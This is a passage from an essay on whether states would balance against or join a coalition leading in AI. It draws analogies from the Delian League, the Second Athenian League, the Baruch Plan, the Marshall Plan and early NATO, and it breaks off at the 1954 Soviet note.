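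Vasquez (1997) argues in *The Realist Paradigm and Degenerative versus Progressive Research Programs* that states do not balance as regularly as Waltz assumed, and that later realists have rescued the claim by redefining its terms. Fiammenghi traces part of the problem to Waltz, who in one chapter presents balance as an unintended outcome and in another emphasises that the system makes states behave alike. Nexon, in *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, thinks realists might save a weak version of the theory but would probably do better with a broader account of how states compete.

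Fiammenghi's way of counting is more useful if a coalition offering AI defence is worried about survival, because one determined great power might still be able to end the coalition's lead even if sixty small states had joined. But each small member matters if the purpose is to keep rogue agents out of as many networks as possible, and for that purpose Schroeder's evidence is more encouraging than Levy and Thompson's.

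### Ancient empires

Balancing may have been more common in modern Europe than elsewhere. In 2007, William Wohlforth and colleagues published eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years of international politics, much of it outside modern Europe, and found no general tendency towards balance. Rome came to dominate the Mediterranean, and the state of Qin conquered all its rivals and unified China in 221 BC. States that might have resisted a rising power often left the fighting to one another, failed to copy its methods, or could not tell early enough which neighbour was the most dangerous. A conqueror that governed its new territory well could use the people and taxes of one defeated state against the next.

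These failures are partly the free-riding that Olson and Zeckhauser described, but with far worse consequences for the free riders. They also suggest that whether a balance forms depends on how quickly the strongest state's lead grows compared with how quickly other states organise. If a coalition can use its AI to build better AI, its rivals may have even less time to organise than Qin's did.

Some evidence points the other way. Motin (2024) argues in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* that in systems of three great powers, the two weaker ones usually ally against the strongest. He examines three historical cases, including the kingdoms of Alexander the Great's successors. If Europe became a third independent power in AI, this pattern suggests it would align with China against an American-led coalition. However, three cases are weak support for that prediction, and the successor kingdoms could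 invade each other.

### The security curve

Fiammenghi tries to fit these findings onto a single curve relating a state's share of the power in its system to its security, by which he means its chance of survival. On this curve, as a state's share of power grows, its security rises, falls and then rises again.

While a state is weak, more power makes it a more attractive ally and a harder target, and its adversaries cannot yet justify organising against it. Once its alliance is strong enough to deter attack, its allies gain less from each further increase while its control over them keeps growing, so some of them leave. Neutral states start to worry about facing the winner alone, and the defections embolden rivals. Fiammenghi uses "security threshold" for the point past which more power makes the state less safe. A state that keeps growing anyway may reach the "absolute security threshold",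 where no combination of rivals can defeat it. The others then have little choice but to bandwagon.

He puts the security threshold at about one-third of military capabilities, the figure from Levy and Thompson's European study, and the absolute threshold at about 45%. The absolute threshold is below 50%, the point at which one state equals all the others combined, because alliances are hard to maintain and members drop out. For example, if the leader has 45% and states with 11% stay neutral, the remaining states have only 44%, which is not enough to match the leader.

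Fiammenghi admits that one-third may look arbitrary and offers it only as a first approximation. For AI, it is not clear what to measure. A coalition might own most of the world's advanced chips but a far smaller share of its soldiers, and nobody knows how much of one makes up for the other. Still, the curve is a useful warning that early success in recruiting members may be a poor guide to what happens next, because the growth that attracted the first members could alarm later ones.

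A leading state can stop growing near the security threshold, as Britain did after 1815 when it took no territory in continental Europe. Because Britain had no possessions to defend there, it could work with France to restrain Russia in the 1830s and with Russia to restrain France in 1840. Alternatively, the state can keep growing and try to soften the opposition by hiding its aims, appealing to an ideology, or paying subsidies. Shared AI defence would count as a subsidy. Fiammenghi expects subsidies to increase as the state passes the security threshold and to shrink once it passes the absolute threshold, when it no longer needs anyone's consent.

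Fiammenghi, drawing on the economist Luca Lambertini, treats the relationship between the leader and its rivals as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better in any single round by cheating but both do better over time if neither cheats. Suppose each side gets 3 points a round while both cooperate, 5 in the round when it cheats, and 1 in every round after that. If there is always a 90% chance of another round, cooperating is worth 30 points on average and cheating now is worth 14. If the chance is 40%, cooperating is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7. A rival that thinks the leader is about to become unbeatable has less reason to expect further rounds of cooperation, so it has a reason to turn against the leader while resistance is still possible, even if the subsidies have been generous so far.

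This makes free AI services less reassuring to a rival than they first appear, because the rival will wonder what they will be worth after the coalition has won. Giving the rival the model's weights would settle that question, but the coalition will hardly want to do so.

### The United States after 1991

The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 left the United States with a lead no state had held before, and no coalition of great powers formed against it. Fiammenghi argues that this was because the United States had already passed the absolute threshold. It got there because its main rival fell apart, so other states had little opportunity to organise first. China, Iran and Russia might dislike American primacy, but they lacked the means to challenge it.

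He gives a different reason for Europe, where governments did not see the United States as a threat and were content to let it pay for part of their defence. When the American defence secretary, Robert Gates, urged them to spend more in 2010, they declined. An AI coalition would need to know which explanation applied to the states around it, because once its lead shrinks, only those that feel safe are likely to refrain from opposing it.

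Some scholars thought that states had already begun to balance against the United States in a milder way. Robert Pape argued in 2005 that the Bush administration's willingness to act alone had made other governments doubt American intentions, and that they were responding with "soft balancing". One of his examples is Turkey's refusal to let American ground troops invade Iraq from its territory. Such steps could not stop the United States, but they made its policy slower and more expensive, and Pape thought they might lead to harder opposition.

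Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth replied in the same year that Pape had mistaken ordinary diplomacy for balancing. Governments also oppose the United States because they disagree with a policy, want to sell something, worry about their own region or hope to please voters. Russia, for example, helped Iran build a nuclear reactor when the Russian nuclear industry badly needed customers. Brooks and Wohlforth count an action as balancing only if it is a response to American power, and they found little evidence that these actions were.

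Their test is demanding but fair, since without it every disagreement with a strong state would support the theory. It is hard to apply to AI because a country can have both commercial and strategic reasons for the same investment. Layne (2006), in *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, describes economic prebalancing, in which states avoid a premature arms race and first try to close the economic and technological gap. A national AI programme could be prebalancing or industrial policy. It would look more like balancing if the government kept paying for a worse model after the coalition had offered it a better one on easy terms.

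How often states appear to balance also depends on when the count ends. In 2005 there was little open opposition to record. Twenty years later, Paine (2025), in *By Land or by Sea*, wrote of a second cold war, with China, Iran, North Korea and Russia seeking to undermine the existing order. Fiammenghi had expected power politics to resume when the American lead began to narrow. Paine's explanation is closer to Walt's, because she thinks these countries' leaders see liberal societies as a threat to their rule. Defense Priorities (2024), an American think tank, describes a continuing dispute between "primacists", who believe that American dominance is stable, and "restrainers", who believe that it provokes the opposition it is meant to prevent.

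### Is a lead in AI more like an army or a navy?

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, argue that balance-of-power theory fits Europe, and perhaps some other continental systems, but not the global system of sea powers. They therefore think the absence of a coalition against the United States was never a puzzle. Over five centuries, great powers often formed coalitions against a dominant state in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power. When sea power became more concentrated, the opposing coalitions became fewer and smaller. Great powers also allied with the leading sea power more often than against it, and in larger groups.

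Part of the explanation is that a large army can cross a border, occupy a country, take its resources and replace its government. A sea power usually has a small army and builds its navy to protect trade. Levy and Thompson write that other states may resent unfair terms of trade, but far less than they fear invasion. The leading sea power also tends to be the leading economy and to provide public goods. Great powers may ally with it for help against a threatening land power, for access to its markets, or for a share of the gains from a war they expect it to win.

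Fiammenghi questions Levy and Thompson's inclusion of Portugal and the Netherlands among the leading sea powers, because he finds it odd to expect a coalition against states that were nowhere near dominating the system. Removing them would still leave Britain and the United States, but the pattern would then depend heavily on how one interprets those two. Levy and Thompson wrote in 2007 that the arrangements of these five centuries probably do not generalise to other systems.

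There is a good case that a coalition leading in AI would resemble a sea power. It would not need to occupy territory, and much of its influence would come from selling services and setting standards. Repairs to widely used software are a public good, as a navy's protection of shipping lanes can be. A mid-sized state might join for familiar reasons, such as protection from a neighbour or access to the best models.

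The coalition could also be compared to a land power. States care most about their territory and their system of government, and Levy and Thompson's argument depends on navies, unlike armies, being poorly suited to threatening either. AI may be well suited to threatening both. A system that can find flaws in any program might let its owner shut down a power grid or disable an army's communications. The coalition's terms could also intrude further into a country than a navy ever did. Inspectors in data centres and foreign monitoring of government networks are closer to an occupation than to a trade agreement, even when the government has consented.

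Small states have another reason for caution. Levy and Thompson claim that sea powers rarely infringed the sovereignty of other leading powers in the more developed parts of the world. But Britain conquered India, and the Dutch conquered Java. A state with no AI industry is perhaps more like Java than like a leading power such as Prussia.

Whether the coalition resembles a dominant land power or a dominant sea power will depend on what it can do and how it behaves. Levy and Thompson write that a dominant land power is threatening because of what it is, and a dominant sea power because of what it does. If outsiders believe the coalition's systems could disable their defences at any time, good conduct will reassure them only a little. If they see the coalition mainly as a supplier, fair terms and reliable service could reassure them a great deal, though bad conduct could undo this. Paine warns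 that the United States is likely to fail if it abandons its maritime habits and starts to erect barriers, threaten its neighbours and undermine global institutions.

Sea powers have threatened each other more than they threatened land powers, because they competed for the same markets and routes. Similarly, the other leading AI state sells its own models and wants its own standards, so it would have reason to oppose the coalition even if the coalition behaved like nineteenth-century Britain. Countries that only buy AI might well join.

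## Athens and its allies: the Delian League and the league that followed

Levy and Thompson found that leading sea powers seldom faced large coalitions in modern times, but ancient Athens faced one. In 478/477 BC Athens began to lead an alliance of Greek cities against Persia. Historians call it the Delian League, and well over a hundred cities eventually joined. Less than fifty years after the alliance began, Sparta, the strongest land power in Greece, voted for war against Athens.

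### The first terms

A Greek alliance under Spartan command defeated a Persian invasion in 480 and 479 BC. Cities on the Aegean islands and the coast of Asia Minor then broke away from Persia, but the Spartan commander Pausanias treated them so badly that they asked Athens to lead them instead. The Athenian general Thucydides records the terms of the new league in his *History of the Peloponnesian War*. Athens decided which cities would contribute ships and which would contribute money. The declared aim was to ravage the Persian king's territory in revenge. The treasury was on the sacred island of Delos, where a congress of the allies met. At first the allies were independent and acted on the congress's decisions.

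Sparta let Athens take the lead because, according to Thucydides, the Spartans wanted to be rid of the Persian war and thought Athens competent and friendly. The cities that joined Athens were therefore balancing against Persia, while Sparta was buck-passing, or leaving the war to others.

Thucydides puts the first assessment at 460 talents of silver. One talent would pay the crew of a trireme, the standard warship, for about two months. The figure is hard to reconcile with the marble lists on which Athens later recorded the share of the tribute it gave to the goddess Athena. Unz (1985) explains in *The Surplus of the Athenian Phoros* that those lists imply only 200 to 250 talents in cash at the start. Many historians conclude that the 460 talents included the value of ships that allies contributed. Blackman (1969) agrees in *The Athenian Navy and Allied Naval Contributions in the Pentecontaetia*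 and finds it plausible that one ship counted as one talent.

Unz objects that Thucydides uses the word for tribute to mean money alone. He also estimates that the league had spent at least 10,000 talents by 450/449 and still had about 5,000 in reserve. An income of 300 to 350 talents a year over 29 years would hardly have covered the spending, let alone left a reserve. His cost estimates rest on rough guesses about fleet sizes and campaign lengths, so they don't settle the matter. If Blackman is right, about half of what the members first owed was in ships, and they had much naval strength to lose.

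### How paying members lost their fleets

No list survives of the allies that originally contributed ships. Blackman thinks a fairly large number did, certainly including the islands of Lesbos, Chios and Samos and very probably Thasos. After 450 BC only Lesbos, Chios and Samos still sent ships regularly.

Members had good reasons to pay money instead of sending ships. A trireme needed about 200 men, and on Unz's figures their pay came to half a talent a month. A city that sent three ships for five months would have spent 7.5 talents on crews, but only 3 talents if it could pay one talent per ship instead. This comparison assumes that members paid their own crews, as Blackman believes, whereas Unz thinks the league paid them. The men also disliked long service away from home. Plutarch writes in *Life of Cimon, 11* that once the Persians had gone, the allies wanted to farm their land in peace.

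Blackman adds a reason other historians had overlooked. Many of the allies' ships dated from around 480, and a well-kept trireme lasted a little over twenty years. Many cities therefore had to replace much of their fleet within a short time in the 460s and 450s. A fixed annual payment may have looked safer than a large bill for new ships.

The payments then strengthened Athens. According to Plutarch, most Athenian generals prosecuted allies who failed to serve, but Cimon accepted money and empty ships from them instead. He sent Athenians to sea in relays, and they gained experience while the allies' money paid their wages. The allies lost the habit of fighting and became "tributary subjects instead of allies". Blackman suspects that Plutarch exaggerated Cimon's part but accepts the account of the empty ships and the training.

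By the time a paying member wanted to leave, it had neither the ships nor the experience to resist. Thucydides blames the allies for this, because most had chosen to pay so that they could stay at home. Athens was also strict about arrears, which were a leading cause of revolt. Blackman points out that this account is better at explaining why the revolts failed than why cities rebelled after choosing the easier burden. He suggests that some of them found paying no easier than supplying ships.

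Members could lose their fleets by rebelling as well as by giving money in place of ships. Naxos, the first member to leave, probably still had ships when Athens besieged it and forced it back into the league. Thasos rebelled in 465 after a dispute with Athens over a mine and trading posts on the mainland. It lost a battle at sea, held out into the third year of a siege, and secretly asked Sparta to invade Attica, the territory of Athens. Sparta agreed, but an earthquake and a revolt by its serfs kept its army at home. Thasos had to surrender its ships, pull down its walls, give up the mine and pay tribute.

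In 454 the league's treasury moved from Delos to Athens. The official reason was fear of the Persians, who had recently destroyed a large league expedition in Egypt. The Athenian leader Pericles later spent some of the money on temples at home, and his opponents called this an insult to Greece. Plutarch's *Life of Pericles* (12) reports his answer that the allies supplied only money, not horses, ships or soldiers, and that Athens owed them no account of it as long as it kept the Persians away. A company might say the same about its customers' fees, but its customers can usually stop buying, while the allies could not freely stop paying.

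The allies that still had fleets did not protect one another. When Samos rebelled in 440, it fought with 70 ships, 20 of them transports, and controlled its own waters for two weeks. But Chios and Lesbos sent 55 ships to help Athens, and Samos surrendered after nine months. The two islands had helped eliminate one of the few navies that might later have supported them.

Mytilene, the main city on Lesbos, rebelled in 428, when plague and the cost of war had weakened Athens. The Athenians learned of the plan early and, according to Thucydides, detained ten Mytilenean ships serving with their fleet and put the crews under guard. The city's harbour defences were only half finished, and its fleet soon retreated. Mytilene's envoys admitted to Sparta that the revolt had started too early and without preparation. The city surrendered in 427, before Spartan help arrived. So a member could keep a navy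 and still be unable to leave, because the leader held part of that navy and could strike first.

### Why Sparta voted for war

Sparta was uneasy about Athens before the league existed. After the Persian army left in 479, the Athenians began to rebuild their city walls. Sparta asked them to stop, arguing that a returning Persian army could use a walled city as a base. Thucydides says the real reason was that Sparta's allies feared the new Athenian fleet. The Athenian statesman Themistocles went to Sparta and stalled while the whole population of Athens built the walls. He then told the Spartans that no city could have an equal voice in common decisions without equal military strength. The walls were defensive, but they would protect a city that could attack by sea. Athens later made Thasos, Aegina and Samos pull down their own walls.

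Trust between Athens and Sparta broke down further in the 460s. Sparta asked for Athenian help in besieging its rebellious serfs, then worried that the Athenians might side with the rebels and sent them home. The offended Athenians left their alliance with Sparta and joined Sparta's enemy Argos. Years of fighting followed, until the two sides agreed a thirty-year truce in 446/445.

The complaints that ended the truce came mostly from Corinth, a rich trading city allied with Sparta. Athens had allied with Corinth's enemy Corcyra, an island with a large navy. It was also besieging Potidaea, a Corinthian colony that belonged to the Delian League, after ordering it to demolish a wall and hand over hostages. Megara also complained that Athens had shut it out of the league's ports, and Aegina, which Athens had forced to pay tribute, secretly pressed for war.

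In 432 BC the Corinthians told the Spartan assembly that Sparta's inaction had let Athens grow, and warned that Sparta's allies might look for help elsewhere. Athenian envoys answered that the allies had asked Athens to lead. They said that Athens had kept its empire out of fear, honour and interest, and could no longer safely give it up because any city that left would join Sparta. King Archidamus wanted two or three years to find money and more allies, and he noted that Athens had offered arbitration. Sthenelaidas, a Spartan official, demanded immediate action, and a clear majority voted that Athens had broken the truce.

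Thucydides writes that the Spartans acted less because of their allies' arguments than because "they feared the growth of the power of the Athenians". Earlier, he says that this growth and fear made the war inevitable. His explanation is close to Waltz's theory, and the Athenian envoys' argument about letting go of their empire resembles the security dilemma.

Historians who stress Corinth's part can find support in the same text. Athens had given up several positions in and near the Peloponnese under the truce, and Sparta had then left it alone for fourteen years. What changed in 432 was that Corinth had new quarrels and threatened to leave Sparta's alliance. Archidamus warned against taking a whole coalition to war for the interests of some members. On this reading, Sparta feared losing an ally more than it feared Athens, and Corinth drew it into the war. The reading is weakest on Corcyra,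 whose navy had made Athens stronger just before the vote.

Another explanation for the war is Athenian policy. Athens did not have to exclude Megara or make such harsh demands of Potidaea, and milder treatment might have left Corinth with few supporters. But Athens offered arbitration under the truce, and Sparta voted for war anyway. Corinth and Athens probably both made war more likely, though Corinth's threat to leave would have worried Sparta much less if Athens had been weak. It is hard to be more definite because the account of what the Spartan voters feared comes from an Athenian, who gives only the general sense of the speeches.

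The cities would not obviously have been freer as allies of Sparta. Thucydides says in *The Peloponnesian War* that Sparta took no tribute from its allies but kept them obedient by setting up oligarchies. Thasos, Potidaea and Mytilene still turned to Sparta for help, because no other Greek power was strong enough to protect a city that left the Delian League.

### A second league with written limits

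Sparta won the war in 404 BC and the Delian League ended. Within thirty years many Greeks resented Spartan control as well, and Athens offered them a new alliance. Its terms survive on stone, published by Attic Inscriptions Online as *Decree inviting states to join the Second Athenian League, 378/7 BC*, and they seem designed to answer complaints about the first league.

Any Greek or non-Greek state in Europe, and any island not under the Persian king, could join. Members would keep whatever constitution they wanted, host no garrison or governor, and pay no tribute. If anyone attacked a member, Athens and the other allies would help with all their strength. Athens renounced the property that it and its citizens held in members' territory and banned Athenians from acquiring more. If an Athenian broke this ban, the allies' representatives could sell the property and share the proceeds with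 whoever had reported it. Anyone who proposed to repeal these terms would lose his rights and property and stand trial before the Athenians and the allies, facing death or exile.

About sixty states joined. The names on the stone include Thasos, Chalcis, Eretria and Carystus, all of which had fought Athens or seen it subdue their island in the previous century. The open invitation was probably not their only reason for joining. *The Aristoteles Decree and the Expansion of the Second Athenian League* (2006) tries to match the names on one side of the stone with campaigns in the literary sources, and a city with an Athenian fleet nearby was choosing somewhat less freely than the decree suggests.

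Athens kept many of the promises. It did not go back to imposing governments on its allies as a general policy, and it never formally restored the tribute. But it collected payments under the milder name of "contributions", and it sent garrisons or governors to a few members in wartime. From 365 it settled its own citizens on Samos. This didn't break the decree, because Samos was not a member, but nearby allies had reason to wonder whether Athens would do the same to them. *Isocrates, IG ii2 43, Greek Propaganda and Imperialism* (1980) describes the new alliance as soon leading to a revival of Athenian imperialism. It seems too harsh to regard the decree as propaganda from the start, as some scholars do, because Athenians made a real sacrifice by giving up property abroad.

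The league also lost its purpose. The decree's stated aim was to make Sparta leave the Greeks free, and in 371 Thebes, one of the first members, broke Sparta's power in battle. In 357 Chios, Rhodes, Cos and Byzantium left the league, which began the Social War, or war of the allies. They objected to Athens' growing dominance, and Mausolus, who governed Caria on the nearby mainland for Persia, encouraged them. The rebels repelled an Athenian attack on Chios and raided islands that Athens held. In 355, with Persia threatening to intervene, Athens accepted their independence.

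These four succeeded where Naxos and Thasos had failed. They had working navies, acted together and had a patron close by, while Athens was much poorer than it had been under Pericles. The evidence can't show which of these mattered most. But the allies' ships probably did more for their independence than the decree did, because its penalties bound individual Athenians and no court could have made Athens itself let a member go.

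### Triremes and AI services

States that pay for AI defence could easily lose the ability to provide their own. A government that buys network monitoring from the coalition has less reason to train its own security staff, while the provider's engineers gain money and practice. Governments may well face the choice between paying and maintaining their own defences when an ageing system needs an expensive replacement, as the allies did in the 460s. Fees for a defensive service could also help pay for a general model that can attack, just as the tribute for fighting Persia paid for the ships that besieged Thasos.

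Most states today differ from Naxos because they have no frontier model to give up. They are more like the small cities that, according to the Athenian orator Andocides, had no ships and got them from Athens. Today's states could lose skilled people and the chance to build a model later.

The dangers of leaving are also different. Athens wanted its members to stay and pay, and it used sieges to keep them. The simplest way for an AI provider to pressure a member is to stop the service, so members would fear abandonment. But a provider that ran a member's network defences and knew where they were weak could still have leverage like the kind Athens had when it held Mytilene's ten ships.

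Software is easier to share than triremes because a provider can give away a copy and keep the original. A member with its own copy of a model's weights would be like Chios, which kept its own fleet. But the copy would age, as triremes did, because attackers would get better models, and the member would need its own engineers to run it.

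## American offers open to the Soviet Union, 1946 to 1955

After the Second World War, the United States twice made an offer that the Soviet Union, its main rival, could formally accept, whereas neither Athenian league had a place for Sparta. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and in 1947 it offered economic aid to the whole of Europe. In 1954 the Soviet Union raised the idea of joining NATO. By the end of May 1955 it had joined none of these arrangements, had built its own atomic bomb and had organised Eastern Europe into a rival bloc. Vyacheslav Molotov dealt with all three episodes as foreign minister, and each time he worried about who would control the organisation.

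### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Advisers including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report for the State Department. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help to make a weapon. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the authority would have spread its plants across several countries, so that no state would be left with all of them if the system broke down.

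President Truman put the financier Bernard Baruch in charge of the negotiations. Baruch toughened the plan and presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed that other countries could run research reactors, make radioactive tracers and produce some power under licence, using material leased from an international authority. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. Once an adequate system of control was working, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority all its knowledge of how to produce atomic energy. An AI coalition would make a comparable offer if it moved its strongest models into an international laboratory and let governments use the safer ones under supervision.

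The order of the steps favoured the United States. One of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, while the Americans would keep their bombs until the controls worked. The Soviet Union would therefore have had to show foreigners its deposits before the United States gave up anything comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have withdrawn after the survey and lost little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same criticism. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that under the plan it would have to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing.

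Even if both sides had complied, the Soviet Union would have stayed behind, because the Americans would have kept their experience of building bombs after giving up the bombs themselves. For example, if the system had collapsed in 1955, and the Americans had then needed one year to make a bomb and the Soviets four, the United States would have had the only bombs for three years. The Soviet Union instead refused, and had its own bomb in August 1949, about three years after Baruch's speech.

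The plan did offer Moscow an advantage, since a world without atomic bombs would have suited the country with the largest army in Europe. OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, explains that Washington wanted to keep the bomb partly because it had sent so many soldiers home. But the Soviet Union would gain this advantage only if the plan reached its last stage, and it doubted that the authority would be neutral. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any such body to be American in practice. A rival would have similar doubts about an AI coalition that asked it to stop training frontier models in return for access to the coalition's models.

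Baruch cared most about punishment. The UN Charter lets any of the Security Council's five permanent members veto penalties, and Baruch insisted that no veto should protect a country that broke the atomic treaty. The Soviet Union was usually in the minority at the UN. According to Mastny's *NATO in the Beholder's Eye* (2002), Stalin insisted on a veto in any international grouping that he could neither prevent nor control.

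Baruch argued that a violator might have a bomb before the Council had finished debating. But critics including Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto made no practical difference. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious penalty would be war, and the other countries could go to war without the Council's permission. The critics seem to have been right, and Baruch's demand to remove the veto made the plan harder for Moscow to accept.

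### The Soviet answer and the bomb

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that reversed Baruch's order. Countries would outlaw atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months. They would then have six months to pass national laws against violations, according to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a press report from that June in the National Library of New Zealand. The United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was making its own. In July, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko added that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators, but he thought the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

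The Soviet position softened a little in the autumn. In October, Skobeltsyn warned Molotov that the delegation looked as if it opposed any verification. In November, Molotov suggested adding special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the veto would still apply, and Stalin approved this two days later. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which presents their telegrams, cautions that this care over wording does not mean Stalin and Molotov thought an agreement possible or even desirable. They also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, and a reasonable-sounding alternative was enough for that.

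On 30 December 1946 the Commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals. Kihss (1946) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune* that the vote was 10–0, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Despite the large majority, the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed. The Soviet bomb test in August 1949 surprised most American intelligence and military planners.

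Stalin would probably have refused any plan. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb. He did not want foreign inspectors in the country, and he seems to have had little fear of an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe think better diplomacy would not have changed the result, and agreement would have needed very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or a Soviet Union content to be a junior power.

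This view is persuasive, but the negotiations were a poor test of it, because even a much less suspicious leader would have had good reasons to refuse Baruch's terms. Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. Many Americans saw no need to offer more, because they expected their atomic monopoly to last for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union used axle grease where Americans used fine lubricating oils. A coalition with a similarly low opinion of its rival's AI laboratories would probably also offer too little.

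### The Marshall Plan

George Marshall, the American secretary of state, said on 5 June 1947 that the United States would help pay for Europe's recovery if the Europeans agreed on a programme. He excluded no country and said that the policy was directed against hunger and poverty, not against any country or doctrine.

Soviet leaders took the Marshall Plan offer seriously. *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky, 1994) reconstructs their response from newly opened Soviet archives. The economist Evgenii Varga told Molotov that the United States was heading for a slump and had to lend money abroad so that foreigners could buy its goods. If so, Moscow might get credits without accepting harsh conditions. Nikolai Novikov, the ambassador in Washington, was more suspicious and thought the plan would lead to an anti-Soviet bloc, but he also recommended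 going to the talks. Moscow encouraged Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia to take part, and Molotov took more than a hundred people with him to Paris, which suggests he was prepared to negotiate.

The talks with the British and French foreign ministers, Ernest Bevin and Georges Bidault, began on 27 June. Molotov wanted each country to list what it needed, so that the Europeans could send the total to Washington. Bevin and Bidault wanted a joint committee to examine every country's needs and resources and coordinate the aid. This would have used the money more efficiently, but it would also have let outsiders study the Soviet economy and influence how Eastern Europe traded. Molotov also wanted a guarantee that Germany would keep paying reparations.

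Early on 30 June Molotov received a telegram based on Soviet spies' reports from London. The American official Will Clayton had met British ministers there, and they had agreed that Germany was the key to Europe's economy and that they would oppose reparations from its current production. The reports were accurate and must have confirmed Molotov's fears. On 2 July he refused, ending the talks, and warned that the British and French plan would split Europe into two groups of states.

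### Did Washington expect a refusal?

There is strong evidence that Western governments wanted Moscow to refuse. Bevin and Bidault separately told the American ambassador in Paris that they hoped it would. A British summary of Clayton's talks recorded that Washington would be satisfied to start with Western Europe and let others join later. Officials feared that Soviet negotiators would haggle for months while Europe's economies worsened. But they could not openly exclude the Soviet Union, because the French and Italian governments had only just removed communists from their coalitions and did not want another fight with the left.

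Western officials did want some of Moscow's allies to join the Marshall Plan. Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, told the American official William Clayton that the Soviet Union could not hold its satellites against the attraction of the aid. American officials meant to require any East European countries that joined to trade less exclusively with Moscow. The Wilson Center's *Romania and the Marshall Plan* describes how Western diplomats tried to attract even Romania, where communists were already taking over.

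So Washington probably expected a refusal and chose terms that made one likely, but it still took a risk. If Molotov had stayed, the Western governments would have had to negotiate with him, and a programme that included Stalin might never have passed the American Congress. Narinsky calls the walkout a serious blunder for this reason. It also puzzled Bidault, who said in September that Molotov "had chosen the only way to lose for sure". Molotov's decision is easier to understand if he cared more about keeping the plan out of Eastern Europe than about spoiling it.

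### Czechoslovakia says yes, then no

For a few days Moscow could not decide what its allies should do. On 5 July it told them to attend the next conference, denounce the plan and walk out with as many other delegations as possible. A day later it told them to wait before replying, and on the night of 7 July to refuse.

By then Czechoslovakia had accepted. When the new instructions arrived, even the communist prime minister, Klement Gottwald, said that his cabinet, a coalition of communists and other parties, would not support him if he tried to reverse the decision. Stalin summoned a delegation to Moscow. According to the minutes of the meeting on 9 July, which Kaplan and Mastný introduced to English readers, he told the ministers that the credits were uncertain and that the plan's real purpose was to isolate the Soviet Union, and he called their decision a question of friendship. The foreign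 minister, Jan Masaryk, reportedly told friends that he had gone to Moscow as the minister of a sovereign state and come back as a lackey. The government in Prague cancelled its acceptance within days of the meeting.

Poland's foreign minister told the American ambassador on 7 July that he was certain his government would attend. Two days later he announced that it would not, and the ambassador found him apologetic. Both Poland and Czechoslovakia had wanted to join the American plan, but someone who saw only the final list of members would have counted them as opponents.

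Britain and France had invited 22 countries. Fourteen accepted and eight refused, which made sixteen participants including the two hosts. From 1948 to 1952 the United States provided about $13 billion, or roughly 5% of its 1948 economic output. According to Saylor Academy, Britain received about 26% of the money, France 18% and West Germany, which joined later, 11%.

The Soviet Union had no comparable money to offer, so it tightened its political control instead. In September 1947 nine communist parties met in Poland and founded the Cominform to coordinate their work. Stalin's lieutenant Andrei Zhdanov told them that the world had divided into two camps. The phrase "two camps" seems to have been a late addition, because Parrish found that early drafts of the speech lack it. He takes this as a sign that Moscow was improvising. The Soviet Union made a more legalistic case in public, where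 Vyshinsky (1947), in his *Speech to U.N. General Assembly*, accused the United States of ignoring the United Nations.

Zhdanov also scolded the French and Italian communists for relying on elections. Violent strikes followed in both countries, but they pushed the two governments further towards the United States. In Eastern Europe, communists removed the remaining opposition parties and took full power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948. In January 1949 the Soviet Union and five of its allies founded Comecon, an economic organisation meant as a response to the Marshall Plan.

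An AI coalition could provoke a similar reaction by offering its services to the rival's partners. The offer might be sincere and the services useful, but the more the partners wanted them, the more reason the rival would have to forbid its partners from accepting. For example, if a partner let the coalition monitor its networks, the rival would lose some influence there and might worry about what the coalition could learn.

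### Western Europe asks for an alliance

Western Europe wanted military protection as well as money. In March 1948, a few weeks after the communists took over in Prague, Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defence treaty. They knew they could not stop the Soviet army alone and asked the United States to commit itself to their defence. Norway feared Moscow would soon demand a treaty like the one it was negotiating with Finland, and also looked to London and Washington for help.

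In April 1949, twelve countries signed the North Atlantic Treaty: the United States, Canada, Norway, Denmark, Iceland, Italy, Portugal and the five signatories of the 1948 Brussels Treaty. The Europeans wanted the United States to lead them, much as the Aegean cities had once asked Athens to do. Some of them worried that the Americans would go home again, as they had after the First World War.

The North Atlantic Treaty lets NATO's members invite another European state to join only if they all agree. When the Soviet Union asked about joining in 1954, it needed the approval of fourteen governments: the twelve founders, plus Greece and Turkey, which had joined in 1952.

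### The Soviet note of March 1954

Molotov's immediate concern in 1954 was the European Defence Community, a planned European army that would include West German soldiers. He had proposed a security treaty for the whole of Europe as an alternative. Western critics replied that he wanted to push the United States out of Europe and destroy NATO.

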